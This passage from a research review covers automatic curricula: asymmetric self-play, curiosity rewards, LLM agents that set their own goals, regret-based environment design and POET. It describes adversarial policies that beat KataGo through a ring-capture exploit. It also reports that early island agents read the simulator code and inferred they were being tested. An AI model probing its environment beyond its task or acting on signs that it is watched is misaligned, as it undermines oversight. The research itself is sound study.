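
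If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ is a scaling factor. Bob earns more by being quick, and Alice earns more when Bob needs longer than it did. If Bob fails, t_B counts as the time that was left after Alice's turn. In an 80-step episode, a 5-step task that defeats Bob earns Alice 75 − 5 = 70 (times γ), while a 30-step task that defeats Bob earns only 50 − 30 = 20. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't yet do. Once Bob has learned it, that task stops paying and Alice has to find another.

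Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in simple environments with finitely many states and no chance events, the process can settle only when Bob knows the fastest route between any two states. If Bob were slow on some route, Alice could earn more reward by setting it as a task.

In a small maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice first set tasks that involved one object, then two, then three. With this practice, Bob needed far fewer attempts to learn a separate task, reaching a flag behind the door, though Sukhbaatar and colleagues didn't count the practice episodes in that comparison. The practice also had to resemble the final task, which always began in the dark. When the light was usually on at the start of practice, the repeat version helped little because Bob rarely had to switch it on. In a harder test, a simulated worm had to swim towards apples and away from bombs. Self-play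 gave faster progress there than two novelty-based methods but a similar final score.

In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI later used Alice and Bob as the only source of training goals for a simulated robot arm that arranges objects on a table. They rewarded Alice when Bob failed to reproduce Alice's arrangement, then tested Bob on held-out tasks designed by people. With one or two blocks, Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack. Agents trained directly on those four tasks learned nothing without a curriculum, and with hand-made curricula they learned no more than pushing and flipping one block.

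In a larger version with up to ten varied objects, Bob could do many tasks zero-shot, including setting a table, but struggled with rolling balls and with stacks of more than three blocks. Bob's success depended on imitation as well as on the choice of goals. Whenever Bob failed, the learning algorithm trained it to copy Alice's actions, and without this training it failed every held-out task. All of this took place in simulation, because Bob has to start from exactly the same arrangement as Alice. More recent systems use language models in the two roles, as proposer and solver.

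### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a free Go program, learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The attacker needed a curriculum because an untrained attacker would have lost every game. It started against early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger opponent whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

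The first attack got KataGo to end the game early while it was behind on points. The attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program. This attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

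The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (roughly, the number of positions searched). KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. Even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Yet amateurs easily beat the attacker, even though the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateurs. This is the same kind of cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) had found very long cycles of this kind in games such as Go. According to Wang and colleagues, it also argued that such games become more transitive as skill increases, which would make a cycle that includes a superhuman program unlikely. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the attacker's strategy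 from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions that the attack produces. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each. Of the two other defences, one alternated training between an attacker and KataGo for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

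| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers capture a ring, though the rings differ in size and shape. A person who knows the idea can defend against any of them, but KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately. Against the December 2023 version, another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The defences made attacks harder. For example, one attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

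Because both kinds of network were vulnerable to the ring, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A copy of KataGo misjudges rings the same way KataGo does, so nothing leads it to form one, and KataGo rarely loses a self-play game because of the mistake. This explanation is plausible but unproven. They also acknowledge that the cause may be deep learning more generally, and they didn't test a Go program trained in a league.

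A league would still have to find the weakness before training could remove it. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo needed fairly little computing power to learn to beat each known attacker, but training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defence.

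## Agents that set their own goals

In asymmetric self-play, one controller sets the tasks and another carries them out. A single agent can also choose its own tasks, without an opponent or a teacher. One way to encourage this is to reward the agent for encountering things it can't yet predict.

### Curiosity rewards

A curiosity-driven agent has an extra network that predicts what the agent will observe after its next action. The agent's reward is the prediction error:

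r = (predicted observation − actual observation)²

added up over all the numbers that make up the observation. In a maze, the error is large in a corridor the agent has never entered and shrinks with every visit, so the agent moves on to other corridors. It explores the whole maze even if nobody has placed a goal in it.

The method fails when the maze contains something the agent can never learn to predict. Suppose a television on one wall shows random static, in which each pixel's brightness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best prediction for a pixel is always 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, that practice can't reduce. Once the agent knows the corridors well enough, it gets the most reward by standing in front of the television.

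One remedy is to reward learning progress, measured as the fall in prediction error, instead of the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, just as it got none for the coin flip. Pathak and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, instead had the network predict only features of the scene that are relevant to the agent's actions. This filters out static that the agent can't influence, but not a television with a remote control, because the agent's button presses have unpredictable results. When Burda and colleagues gave a maze-running agent such a remote control in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), it learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

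### Autotelic agents

Curiosity rewards an agent for being surprised, whatever it happens to be doing. Other agents pick a definite goal and try to reach it. Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues, who surveyed this work in 2022, call them autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". A robot arm with a block on a table might repeat these steps:

1. The agent picks a goal from a goal space, for example "the block is at the left edge".
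2. It acts for a while, using a policy that takes the goal as an input along with the observation.
3. It compares the result with the goal and gives itself a reward.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy, and the result changes which goals the agent is likely to pick next, often according to learning progress.

A failed attempt can still be useful. If the block ends up in the middle of the table, the agent can store the attempt as an example of how to move a block to the middle.

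The goal space limits which goals an agent can set. If a person has defined goals as block positions, the agent will never decide to spin the block or build a tower from several. Some agents learn their goal space from experience or take goals from language, which gives them a wider choice but makes step 3 harder. Checking a block's position takes one subtraction, but there is no obvious test for a goal like "build something interesting".

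### Voyager and its successors

In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and uses the language model GPT-4 to choose its goals. GPT-4 reads a description of the agent's inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures, then proposes a next task, such as making a stone pickaxe once the agent has a wooden one. It also writes a short program to carry out the task and revises it if the game returns errors. In a separate call, GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager saves the program in a library so that later programs can call it. GPT-4's weights never change, so everything Voyager learns is stored in the library and its record of past tasks.

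Some later game agents depend more on people for their goals. Google DeepMind built SIMA (2024) to follow instructions in many simulated worlds. Google DeepMind (2026) presents its successor, SIMA 2, as a companion that reasons and converses while playing games such as *No Man's Sky*. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) is closer to Voyager. Its language model proposes its own tasks and keeps notes in files, but the program has a fixed step that requires the model to propose a task.

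Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is this machine playing?* that an engineered signal still defined progress in earlier work on curiosity and self-set goals. Their experiment at MIT had no reward, no verifier and no rule for choosing tasks.

### Thirty hours on an island

The agents, all named Eko, were copies of the coding assistant Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 4.7. Each had a simulated body on its own island, with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the tallest of which was a column called the Spire. An agent received the position, size and colour of every object as text, and could move, jump, stop, pick things up, place them and throw them. If it threw the rock hard enough, the impact created new cubes, but nobody told the agents this.

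Thirteen agents ran for 30 hours each. Every hour, the researchers' program restored the island and cleared the model's conversation, but kept the agent's files. These included a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques, which the agent read at the start of the next hour. As with Voyager, the model's weights stayed the same.

The first message was just "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic reply told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The hourly resets also helped, because without them agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. In early trials, agents read the simulator's code, found parallel runs and inferred that they were in an experiment. The researchers then isolated each agent from the code and from other runs.

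The agents started from identical conditions but spent their time very differently. Eight climbed the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Some built towers, bowled the rock at cubes or threw cubes through the ring. One agent made juggling steadily harder for itself. It began by throwing a block and trying to catch it, then walked away and came back before catching it, and later juggled several objects at once.

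The agent whose run the paper illustrates developed differently. In its first 13 hours it climbed the Spire, discovered how to make new cubes, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and tested how jumping affects a throw. From hour 15 to hour 30 it mostly laid patterns on the ground, including a star, an octagon and several constellations. It made a new pattern each hour from the same twelve cubes, rock and ring. The tasks in the run showed little sign of getting harder, and nothing in the set-up pushed the agent towards harder ones.

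### What the agents learned

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful in the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues assigned them four goals, with one hour on a fresh island for each. They compared these agents with 13 new ones whose memory files contained only the starting instructions.

| Goal | After 30 hours | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
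| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores; every agent beat 4 blocks |

The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so the first goal favours agents that know how to make more cubes. A new agent could also learn how within the hour. One new agent built two towers, declared the goal met and kept exploring. It then noticed an extra cube near the rock, threw the rock to make more cubes and finished with at least five towers.

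The researchers next tested whether the advantage came from particular notes. They deleted every mention of one technique or belief from one agent's files, then ran the edited and original versions five times on each goal. Without its notes on making cubes, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on the other goals didn't change. When agent 1 lost its notes on throwing in mid-jump, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it put more objects there, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

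These deletions are the study's strongest evidence because they link a specific note to a specific ability. However, they cover only three selected agents, and all five repetitions used the same agent's memory.

The third deletion removed a mistaken note in which Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Deleting this advice significantly improved its tallest tower. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and advised its later self not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform and spent most of its run drawing figures on the ground.

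The agents had no verifier, so they had to catch such errors themselves, and sometimes they did. Agent 10 recorded ten successful cycles of juggling two blocks and built a monument to mark them. It then tried 50 cycles, which its program reported finishing in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and down, so the agent worked out that it had been grabbing most blocks again just after releasing them. It cancelled the record, added a longer wait and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

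### The mid-air throw

The agents also found a technique that the researchers didn't know about. A block thrown during a jump keeps part of the agent's own velocity. The simulator computes the block's launch velocity as

v(block) = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·v(body)

where s is the chosen speed (at most 10), d the direction of the throw and u a unit vector pointing up. Throwing while rising therefore sends the block higher, and throwing while falling sends it less high.

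Agent 1 worked out by experiment that a thrown block inherits the thrower's velocity. Its standing throw reached a height of 19.55, and it expected a throw during a jump to reach about 26. The block reached 32.24. The agent suspected that the block had inherited the agent's upward motion, and predicted that a throw on the way down would go less high than usual. That throw reached 16.27, below the standing throw even though the agent was in the air. Inherited velocity could explain both results, unlike the extra height of a jump.

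Seven agents recorded the technique in their files. Six met a stricter test of discovery, which required them to explain the transfer of velocity and run an experiment that ruled out other explanations, such as the block having been released from higher up. Press reports, including UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, credit six agents.

The technique was new to the researchers because they hadn't asked for it. A coding model, GPT-5.5, had added the last term of the formula when it wrote the island's code from their general description. So the agents discovered a real property of their world, but anyone could have found it by reading the code.

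### The influence of the prompt and the model

The agents' instructions encouraged something like play, although nobody told them to play. A file called SOUL.md described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The system prompt called it "a being living in your world".

To test how much this mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which suggests that the description of a curious character wasn't necessary. The test doesn't show what the agents would do without any encouragement, because the automatic replies, memory instructions and other settings stayed the same. The memory instructions told agents to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which may partly explain their scientific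 manner.

The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the file. Five agents using GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex and five using Kimi K2.6 with Kimi Code had the full instructions but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one Codex agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported making a ground pattern. The Codex agents also spent more of their time resting or editing files. Since each model ran in its own coding assistant, the experiment can't separate the model's effect from the software's.

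### Whether the agents were playing

Cloos and colleagues define play by behaviour, using four signs from earlier writing on human and animal play: inventing unnecessary rules, returning to an activity in a changed form, make-believe, and pursuing an activity for its own sake while changing or dropping its goals as it develops. A language model searched the records for episodes with at least one of these signs. It found 495 in the 13 Claude runs, or about 38 per run, compared with 15 per run for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Kimi. These counts depend on how the judging model interpreted the agents' own words, although the researchers required each episode to include physical action.

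Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the cognitive functions behind the behaviour. According to UNN, she thinks the models may be playing but that the paper doesn't establish this. The paper makes no claim about enjoyment or internal mechanisms, but in an interview for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos called the improvement on new tasks causal evidence that this play shares some basic mechanisms with human and animal play.

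The experiment doesn't support that claim. It shows that notes from 30 hours on the island helped agents do other things on the same island. Agents told to spend 30 hours mapping the terrain and testing every object might have written notes that were as good or better, but the study has no such group. It also can't show whether the bowling and the constellations taught the agents anything, because the researchers deleted only notes about making, stacking and throwing cubes.

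## Environment design by regret: a teacher that searches for the learner's weaknesses

An agent that chooses its own tasks can avoid whatever it does badly. One of the island agents rated jumping as useless for climbing and never got onto a platform. In unsupervised environment design, a separate teacher program chooses the levels and looks for such weaknesses. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. People write a simulator but leave some settings open, such as where the walls go, and the teacher fills them in to suit the student's current ability.

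### Why a teacher should maximise regret

A low score doesn't always reveal a weakness, because the level may be impossible for everyone. Regret therefore compares the student with the best that any agent could do on the same level:

regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here θ is a level, π is the student's policy, π* is the best policy for that level, and U is the average return that a policy gets there. Three mazes show the difference between low scores and high regret:

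| Maze | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly mastered | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Solvable but not yet learned | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A teacher that only minimises the student's score picks the first maze, where the student can learn nothing, while one that maximises regret picks the third.

Dennis and colleagues saw the first kind of failure in two experiments. In one, their score-minimising teacher built mazes with unreachable goals. In the other, the teacher pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot while the researchers gradually raised the limit on how hard it could push. Once the limit was gone, the score-minimising teacher drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while a regret-maximising teacher kept the task solvable.

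These teachers correspond to older rules for deciding when probabilities are unknown. A teacher that generates random levels follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all cases as equally likely. The score-minimising teacher follows Wald's maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst-case outcome. The regret-maximising teacher follows Savage's 1951 rule, which is to choose the option whose largest avoidable loss is smallest.

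### PAIRED: two students and an adversary

Nobody can compute regret exactly in a complex simulator, because that would require the best policy for every level. Dennis and colleagues estimated it by adding a second student. Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks. The protagonist is the student that the researchers care about, the antagonist is the second student, and the adversary is the teacher. Each round has four steps:

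1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then one wall block at a time.
2. Both students attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The learning algorithm uses this number as the reward for the adversary and the antagonist, and its negative as the reward for the protagonist.

An unsolvable maze earns the adversary nothing, because both students score 0. Among mazes that the protagonist fails, the adversary earns more from easy ones, because discounting gives a higher reward when the antagonist reaches the goal quickly. The adversary therefore does best with the simplest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, and has to find a harder one once the protagonist learns it.

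Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists zero-shot on human-designed mazes. PAIRED's protagonists reached the goal in 40% of attempts on a maze called Labyrinth and in 18% on one called Maze. Agents trained on random levels never reached the goal in either maze, and agents trained by the score-minimising teacher reached it in 10% of attempts on Labyrinth and never on Maze. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten attempts per run.

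This comparison favoured PAIRED, however. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports that PAIRED's adversary could place up to 50 wall blocks, while the random mazes were limited to 25. When both methods had a limit of 50, random mazes produced better agents than PAIRED. Much of PAIRED's early advantage may therefore have come from the extra walls.

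PAIRED's adversary is also difficult to train. It makes dozens of decisions to build a maze and then receives a single reward, so it is hard to tell which walls mattered. In the car-racing simulator, the adversary exploited differences between the two students until the protagonist drove poorly even on simple tracks.

### Prioritized Level Replay

Another option is to generate levels at random and keep the useful ones. Prioritized Level Replay stores the levels with the highest scores. Before each episode, it either replays a stored level or draws a new one. It then scores the student's attempt, and a new level can replace the stored level that is least likely to be replayed. The replay probability of each stored level is

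P = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_age

where P_score favours high-scoring levels and P_age favours levels that the student hasn't played for a long time, since their scores may be out of date. The setting ρ controls the balance between the two.

The original version scored levels by the error in the student's predictions of its own return. On the Procgen video games, Jiang found that it significantly narrowed the gap between training and new levels in 7 of 16 games, compared with 2 for teacher-student curriculum learning. (DeepMind's AdA also used a form of level replay.)

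Jiang and colleagues then made a robust version with two changes. It scores levels by estimated regret, and the student trains only on replayed levels. If half the episodes use new levels, the student trains on only half the data it collects.

This version needs no second student, because it estimates regret from the student's value network. This network looks at each observation and predicts the return still to come, V. There are two common estimates, both averaged over the T steps of an episode:

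MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − V)

PVL = (1/T) Σ max(A, 0)

In Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), R_max is the highest return the student has achieved on the level. In positive value loss (PVL), A is roughly how much better the outcome was than the network had predicted at that step, and steps with worse outcomes than predicted count as zero.

Suppose the best possible return on a level is 0.8, the student's best attempt so far scored 0.7, and its value network correctly predicts 0.2 throughout. MaxMC is then 0.5, close to the true regret of 0.6. But if the student has never reached the goal and its value network predicts 0, MaxMC is 0, the same as for an unsolvable maze.

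Jiang and colleagues compared the methods in mazes with a budget of 25 blocks for everyone. The table gives mean returns on held-out mazes after 250 million training steps, averaged over ten runs:

| Held-out maze | Random levels | PAIRED | Original level replay | Robust level replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Large corridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
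| Sixteen rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean of all eight test mazes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The robust version did best on average even though it updated the student half as often. Extra training to equalise the number of updates raised its mean to 0.7. On replicas of 20 Formula 1 tracks, it also did better than training on random levels, while PAIRED did worse, even with level replay added.

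The advantage depends on how rare useful levels are. When Jiang and colleagues raised the block budget to 50, agents trained on random mazes solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps, as did agents trained with each of the replay methods.

### ACCEL: editing the levels that cause trouble

Prioritized Level Replay draws each new candidate level at random, even after finding a useful one. ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), instead makes small changes to levels that the student has just replayed. In the maze experiments, it starts from empty rooms. After training the student on a stored maze, it adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, then has the student attempt the edited maze without training on it. If the estimated regret is high, ACCEL stores the edited maze and may edit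 it again later. The edits accumulate, so the mazes become complex even though no rule requires complexity.

ACCEL relies on small edits usually changing regret only a little. Some edits change it much more, since a single block can seal off the goal and reduce the regret to zero. But ACCEL needs only some of the edits to produce useful levels, because it discards the rest.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the trained agents zero-shot on mazes of 51 × 51 squares, far larger than their training mazes. ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of episodes and agents trained with Prioritized Level Replay in 25%. All the other methods, including domain randomisation, failed. The successful agents approximately followed the left-hand rule, keeping to the wall on their left until they reached the goal. This strategy works in a maze of any size whose walls are all connected, so the transfer to larger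 mazes may reflect one widely applicable rule rather than a broad ability to navigate.

The second test used a simulated two-legged robot that had to cross rough ground, stumps, pits and stairs. Eight settings controlled the terrain. Averaged over five test environments and ten runs, ACCEL's agents achieved almost 75% of the best performance. This was nearly three times the result for Prioritized Level Replay, which did better than domain randomisation and the other methods. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that most random terrains were too hard to teach the robot anything, so it may have learned to stand still to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling.

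ACCEL still left difficult terrain mostly unsolved. In a version with five settings, its agents crossed 12% of new, extremely challenging terrains, compared with 1% for Prioritized Level Replay. Parker-Holder and colleagues also tried editing without the simple starting levels, and found that starting simple contributed more to the improvement in the walking task than in the mazes. Part of ACCEL's success therefore depends on people knowing what a simple level looks like, which is harder to tell in a game like hide-and-seek.

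### The minimax-regret guarantee and its assumptions

The main theoretical argument for these methods concerns the student's worst level. A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret on any level as small as possible:

π = argmin over π of [ max over θ of regret(π, θ) ]

Dennis and colleagues proved that PAIRED's protagonist has such a policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof also requires that the antagonist and the adversary could not do better by changing their strategies together. It treats these two as one player whose gains are the protagonist's losses, so the classical theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies.

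Jiang and colleagues extended the result to level replay. Let p be the share of episodes in which the student trains on the highest-regret levels, with random levels in the remaining 1 − p. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret exceeds the best achievable value by at most

2 (B_max − B_min) (1 − p)

where B_max and B_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the training uses random levels, the bound is 1. This promises nothing, because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. If the student never trains on random levels, the bound is 0, which is why the robust version discards that data. ACCEL has the same guarantee.

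A policy with low worst-case regret can still fail some solvable mazes. Dennis and colleagues proved that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level under two conditions. First, some single policy must be able to succeed on all of them. Second, the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the range of returns among successes and the range among failures.

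The toy maze from the start of this report doesn't meet the second condition. With γ = 0.99, the fastest success takes 18 steps and returns 0.83, while the slowest takes 100 steps and returns 0.37. These returns differ by more than 0.4, which is larger than the 0.37 gap between the slowest success and failure. A policy could therefore lower its worst-case regret by solving short mazes quickly and failing long ones. With γ = 0.995, the two returns are 0.91 and 0.61, and the condition holds.

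The guarantee may not hold for trained systems, even when the reward is suitable. Neither Dennis and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues proved that training reaches an equilibrium, and networks that learn against each other can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. The program also maximises an estimate of regret instead of regret itself. The guarantee covers only the levels in the task space and the reward that people defined, so an agent with low regret could still pursue an unintended goal elsewhere.

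### When the worst-case regret can't fall

Even at equilibrium, a regret-maximising teacher can stop helping the student learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other, but the student can't see which maze it is in. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong arm gives −1. The student can only guess, so its average return is 0. The best possible return on each maze is 1, so its regret stays at 1 on both.

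The task space also contains ordinary mazes in which the goal is worth 0.9. A student that can't solve these at all has a regret of 0.9, which is less than 1. At equilibrium, the teacher shows each of the two T-mazes half the time and never shows an ordinary maze. The student has already minimised its worst-case regret, even if it never learns to solve an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

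A student that can only guess solves each T-maze half the time, so a teacher using learnability would also keep choosing T-mazes, while one using learning progress would move on to other levels.

ReMiDi, a method by Beukman and colleagues, keeps regret but applies it in stages. It first finds a minimax-regret policy and the levels the teacher uses at equilibrium. It then fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels, removes them from the teacher's choices and repeats the game with the remaining levels. In the example, the second stage leaves the student guessing in the T-mazes but trains it on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues proved that each stage leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never increases the worst-case regret on the remaining ones.

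Keeping the student's behaviour fixed can prevent it from taking the best action in other levels. If an ordinary maze begins exactly like a T-maze, the student must act the same way in both until they look different, even if another action would be better in the ordinary maze. The complete procedure also continues until the teacher has used every level, which isn't feasible in a large task space. Beukman and colleagues call ReMiDi a proof of concept. They report that it significantly outperformed standard regret-based training in settings with high regret that no student could reduce, and that it kept learning after the standard method had stopped.

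### Whether the estimates measure regret

In practice, the teachers may not be maximising regret at all. Rutherford and colleagues tested two common estimates of regret, MaxMC and PVL, in JaxNav, their robot simulator. Using the best agent trained with Prioritized Level Replay, they collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. MaxMC didn't correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. On solvable levels, true regret generally falls as the success rate rises, so MaxMC tended to give higher scores to levels with lower regret. PVL correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that many levels the agent had mastered also received high scores.

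Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network causes the problem. The robot sees only a small part of the map, so the network can't predict the robot's return accurately, and both estimates depend on that prediction.

Their next experiment suggests that the problem lies in the estimates, not in regret itself. They built a teacher that scored each level as 1 − p, where p is the student's success rate, and gave it only solvable levels, where this score is close to the true regret. The teacher matched their own method, Sampling for Learnability, both on each agent's worst maps and on maps designed by people, which none of the teachers using the usual estimates did. When they put unsolvable levels back in, the same score worked poorly because an unsolvable level gets the maximum score of 1.

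Sampling for Learnability also did better in two other simulators. In the standard mazes, its agents were more reliable on their worst levels than agents trained with Prioritized Level Replay or ACCEL, although most methods scored about the same on hand-designed mazes. In XLand-MiniGrid, where the task's rules also vary, its agents outperformed those trained with Prioritized Level Replay or on random levels over five runs.

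These results are strong evidence against MaxMC and PVL in the environments tested, but learnability isn't a complete replacement for regret. Rutherford and colleagues' formula needs tasks with a clear success or failure, and their method relies on random generation to produce useful levels.

### Better estimates and larger environments

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tried to improve the regret estimate. They argue that PVL is poorly suited to difficult levels because it rewards attempts that go better than expected, and attempts at those levels usually go worse. MaxMC is also limited because it needs at least one good attempt, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

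Their estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, looks for missed opportunities. Suppose the student comes within sight of the goal, where its value network predicts a return of 0.8, then turns away and ends with nothing. If the prediction was right, a better agent could have got about 0.8. The estimate is therefore

regret ≈ (best prospect along the path) − (what the student went on to get)

where the best prospect is the highest value of the rewards collected so far plus the predicted return from there, with the usual discount. The program averages this over different starting points and lengths of path.

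The estimate still depends on the value network, which may wrongly predict a good return in an unsolvable maze. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level the student has never solved. This removes unsolvable levels, but also solvable ones that are still too hard.

Mead and colleagues combined the estimate with a new way of building levels. In a maze with a key and a locked door, most random layouts let the student ignore both. Few place the door across the only route to the goal, and these require a much more complex policy. Such layouts become harder to find by random search as the maze grows. Mead and colleagues went back to a trained generator but had it build each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it. They can then reward the generator for each part according to what the student does there, instead of once for the whole maze. The generator also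 gets no misleading feedback about walls the student never saw.

Mead and colleagues report that their estimate beat the existing ones and that the combination consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in large environments. If these results hold elsewhere, PAIRED's adversary may have failed more because its feedback was sparse and inaccurate than because training a teacher is a bad idea.

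Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, considered the case where a teacher can use only a small number of training levels. Their teacher doesn't use regret. It looks at the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels, chooses the next training level and receives the reward

R = (total improvement in the scores) − η × (unevenness of the improvement)

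where η sets the penalty for helping the student on some levels much more than on others. Because every decision by the teacher requires a period of student training, a second model generates artificial examples of how students' scores change. Li and colleagues report better results than PAIRED, ACCEL and random levels under these limits. The teacher itself is expensive to train, however, so the method makes most sense when the same teacher will train many students.

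### When the student stops being able to learn

Choosing good levels doesn't help if the student can no longer learn from them. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* examined this problem in Kinetix, a simulator of physics tasks built from shapes, joints and thrusters. In the most complex version, Prioritized Level Replay kept giving high scores to levels that the student rarely solved and that had low learnability. This looks like regret stagnation, but the students also showed signs of damage. Their network weights kept growing, their internal representations became less varied, and their value networks got worse at ranking good outcomes above bad ones.

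These problems can reinforce each other. PVL and MaxMC both use the student's value network, so if its predictions get worse, the choice of levels may get worse too.

The researchers then stabilised the student without changing the teacher. They limited the size of the network's weights and had the value network predict a probability for each range of returns instead of a single number. Together, the two changes improved results for Prioritized Level Replay, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability with the same number of training steps. In the most complex version of Kinetix, limiting the weights alone worked about as well as making both changes. The experiments show that a student can fail to improve even when it could have learned more from the same teacher, though they don't prove that growing weights cause the decline.

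## Environments that evolve or are generated by other models

Regret-based teachers usually train a single student and can do little if that student gets stuck. An earlier method, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), trains many agents at once, each in its own environment. It evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged walkers that learn to cross them.

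### POET

POET starts with one flat course and one walker, whose neural network has random weights. Five settings describe a course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. The program then repeats four steps:

1. At intervals, it copies courses on which the walker scores at least 200 points and changes the copies' settings at random, for example by making the stumps slightly taller.
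2. It tries the parent course's walker on each copy and discards the copy if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it favours courses that differ most from earlier ones.
3. Each walker practises on its own course. The learning algorithm tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and moves the weights towards the versions that scored well.
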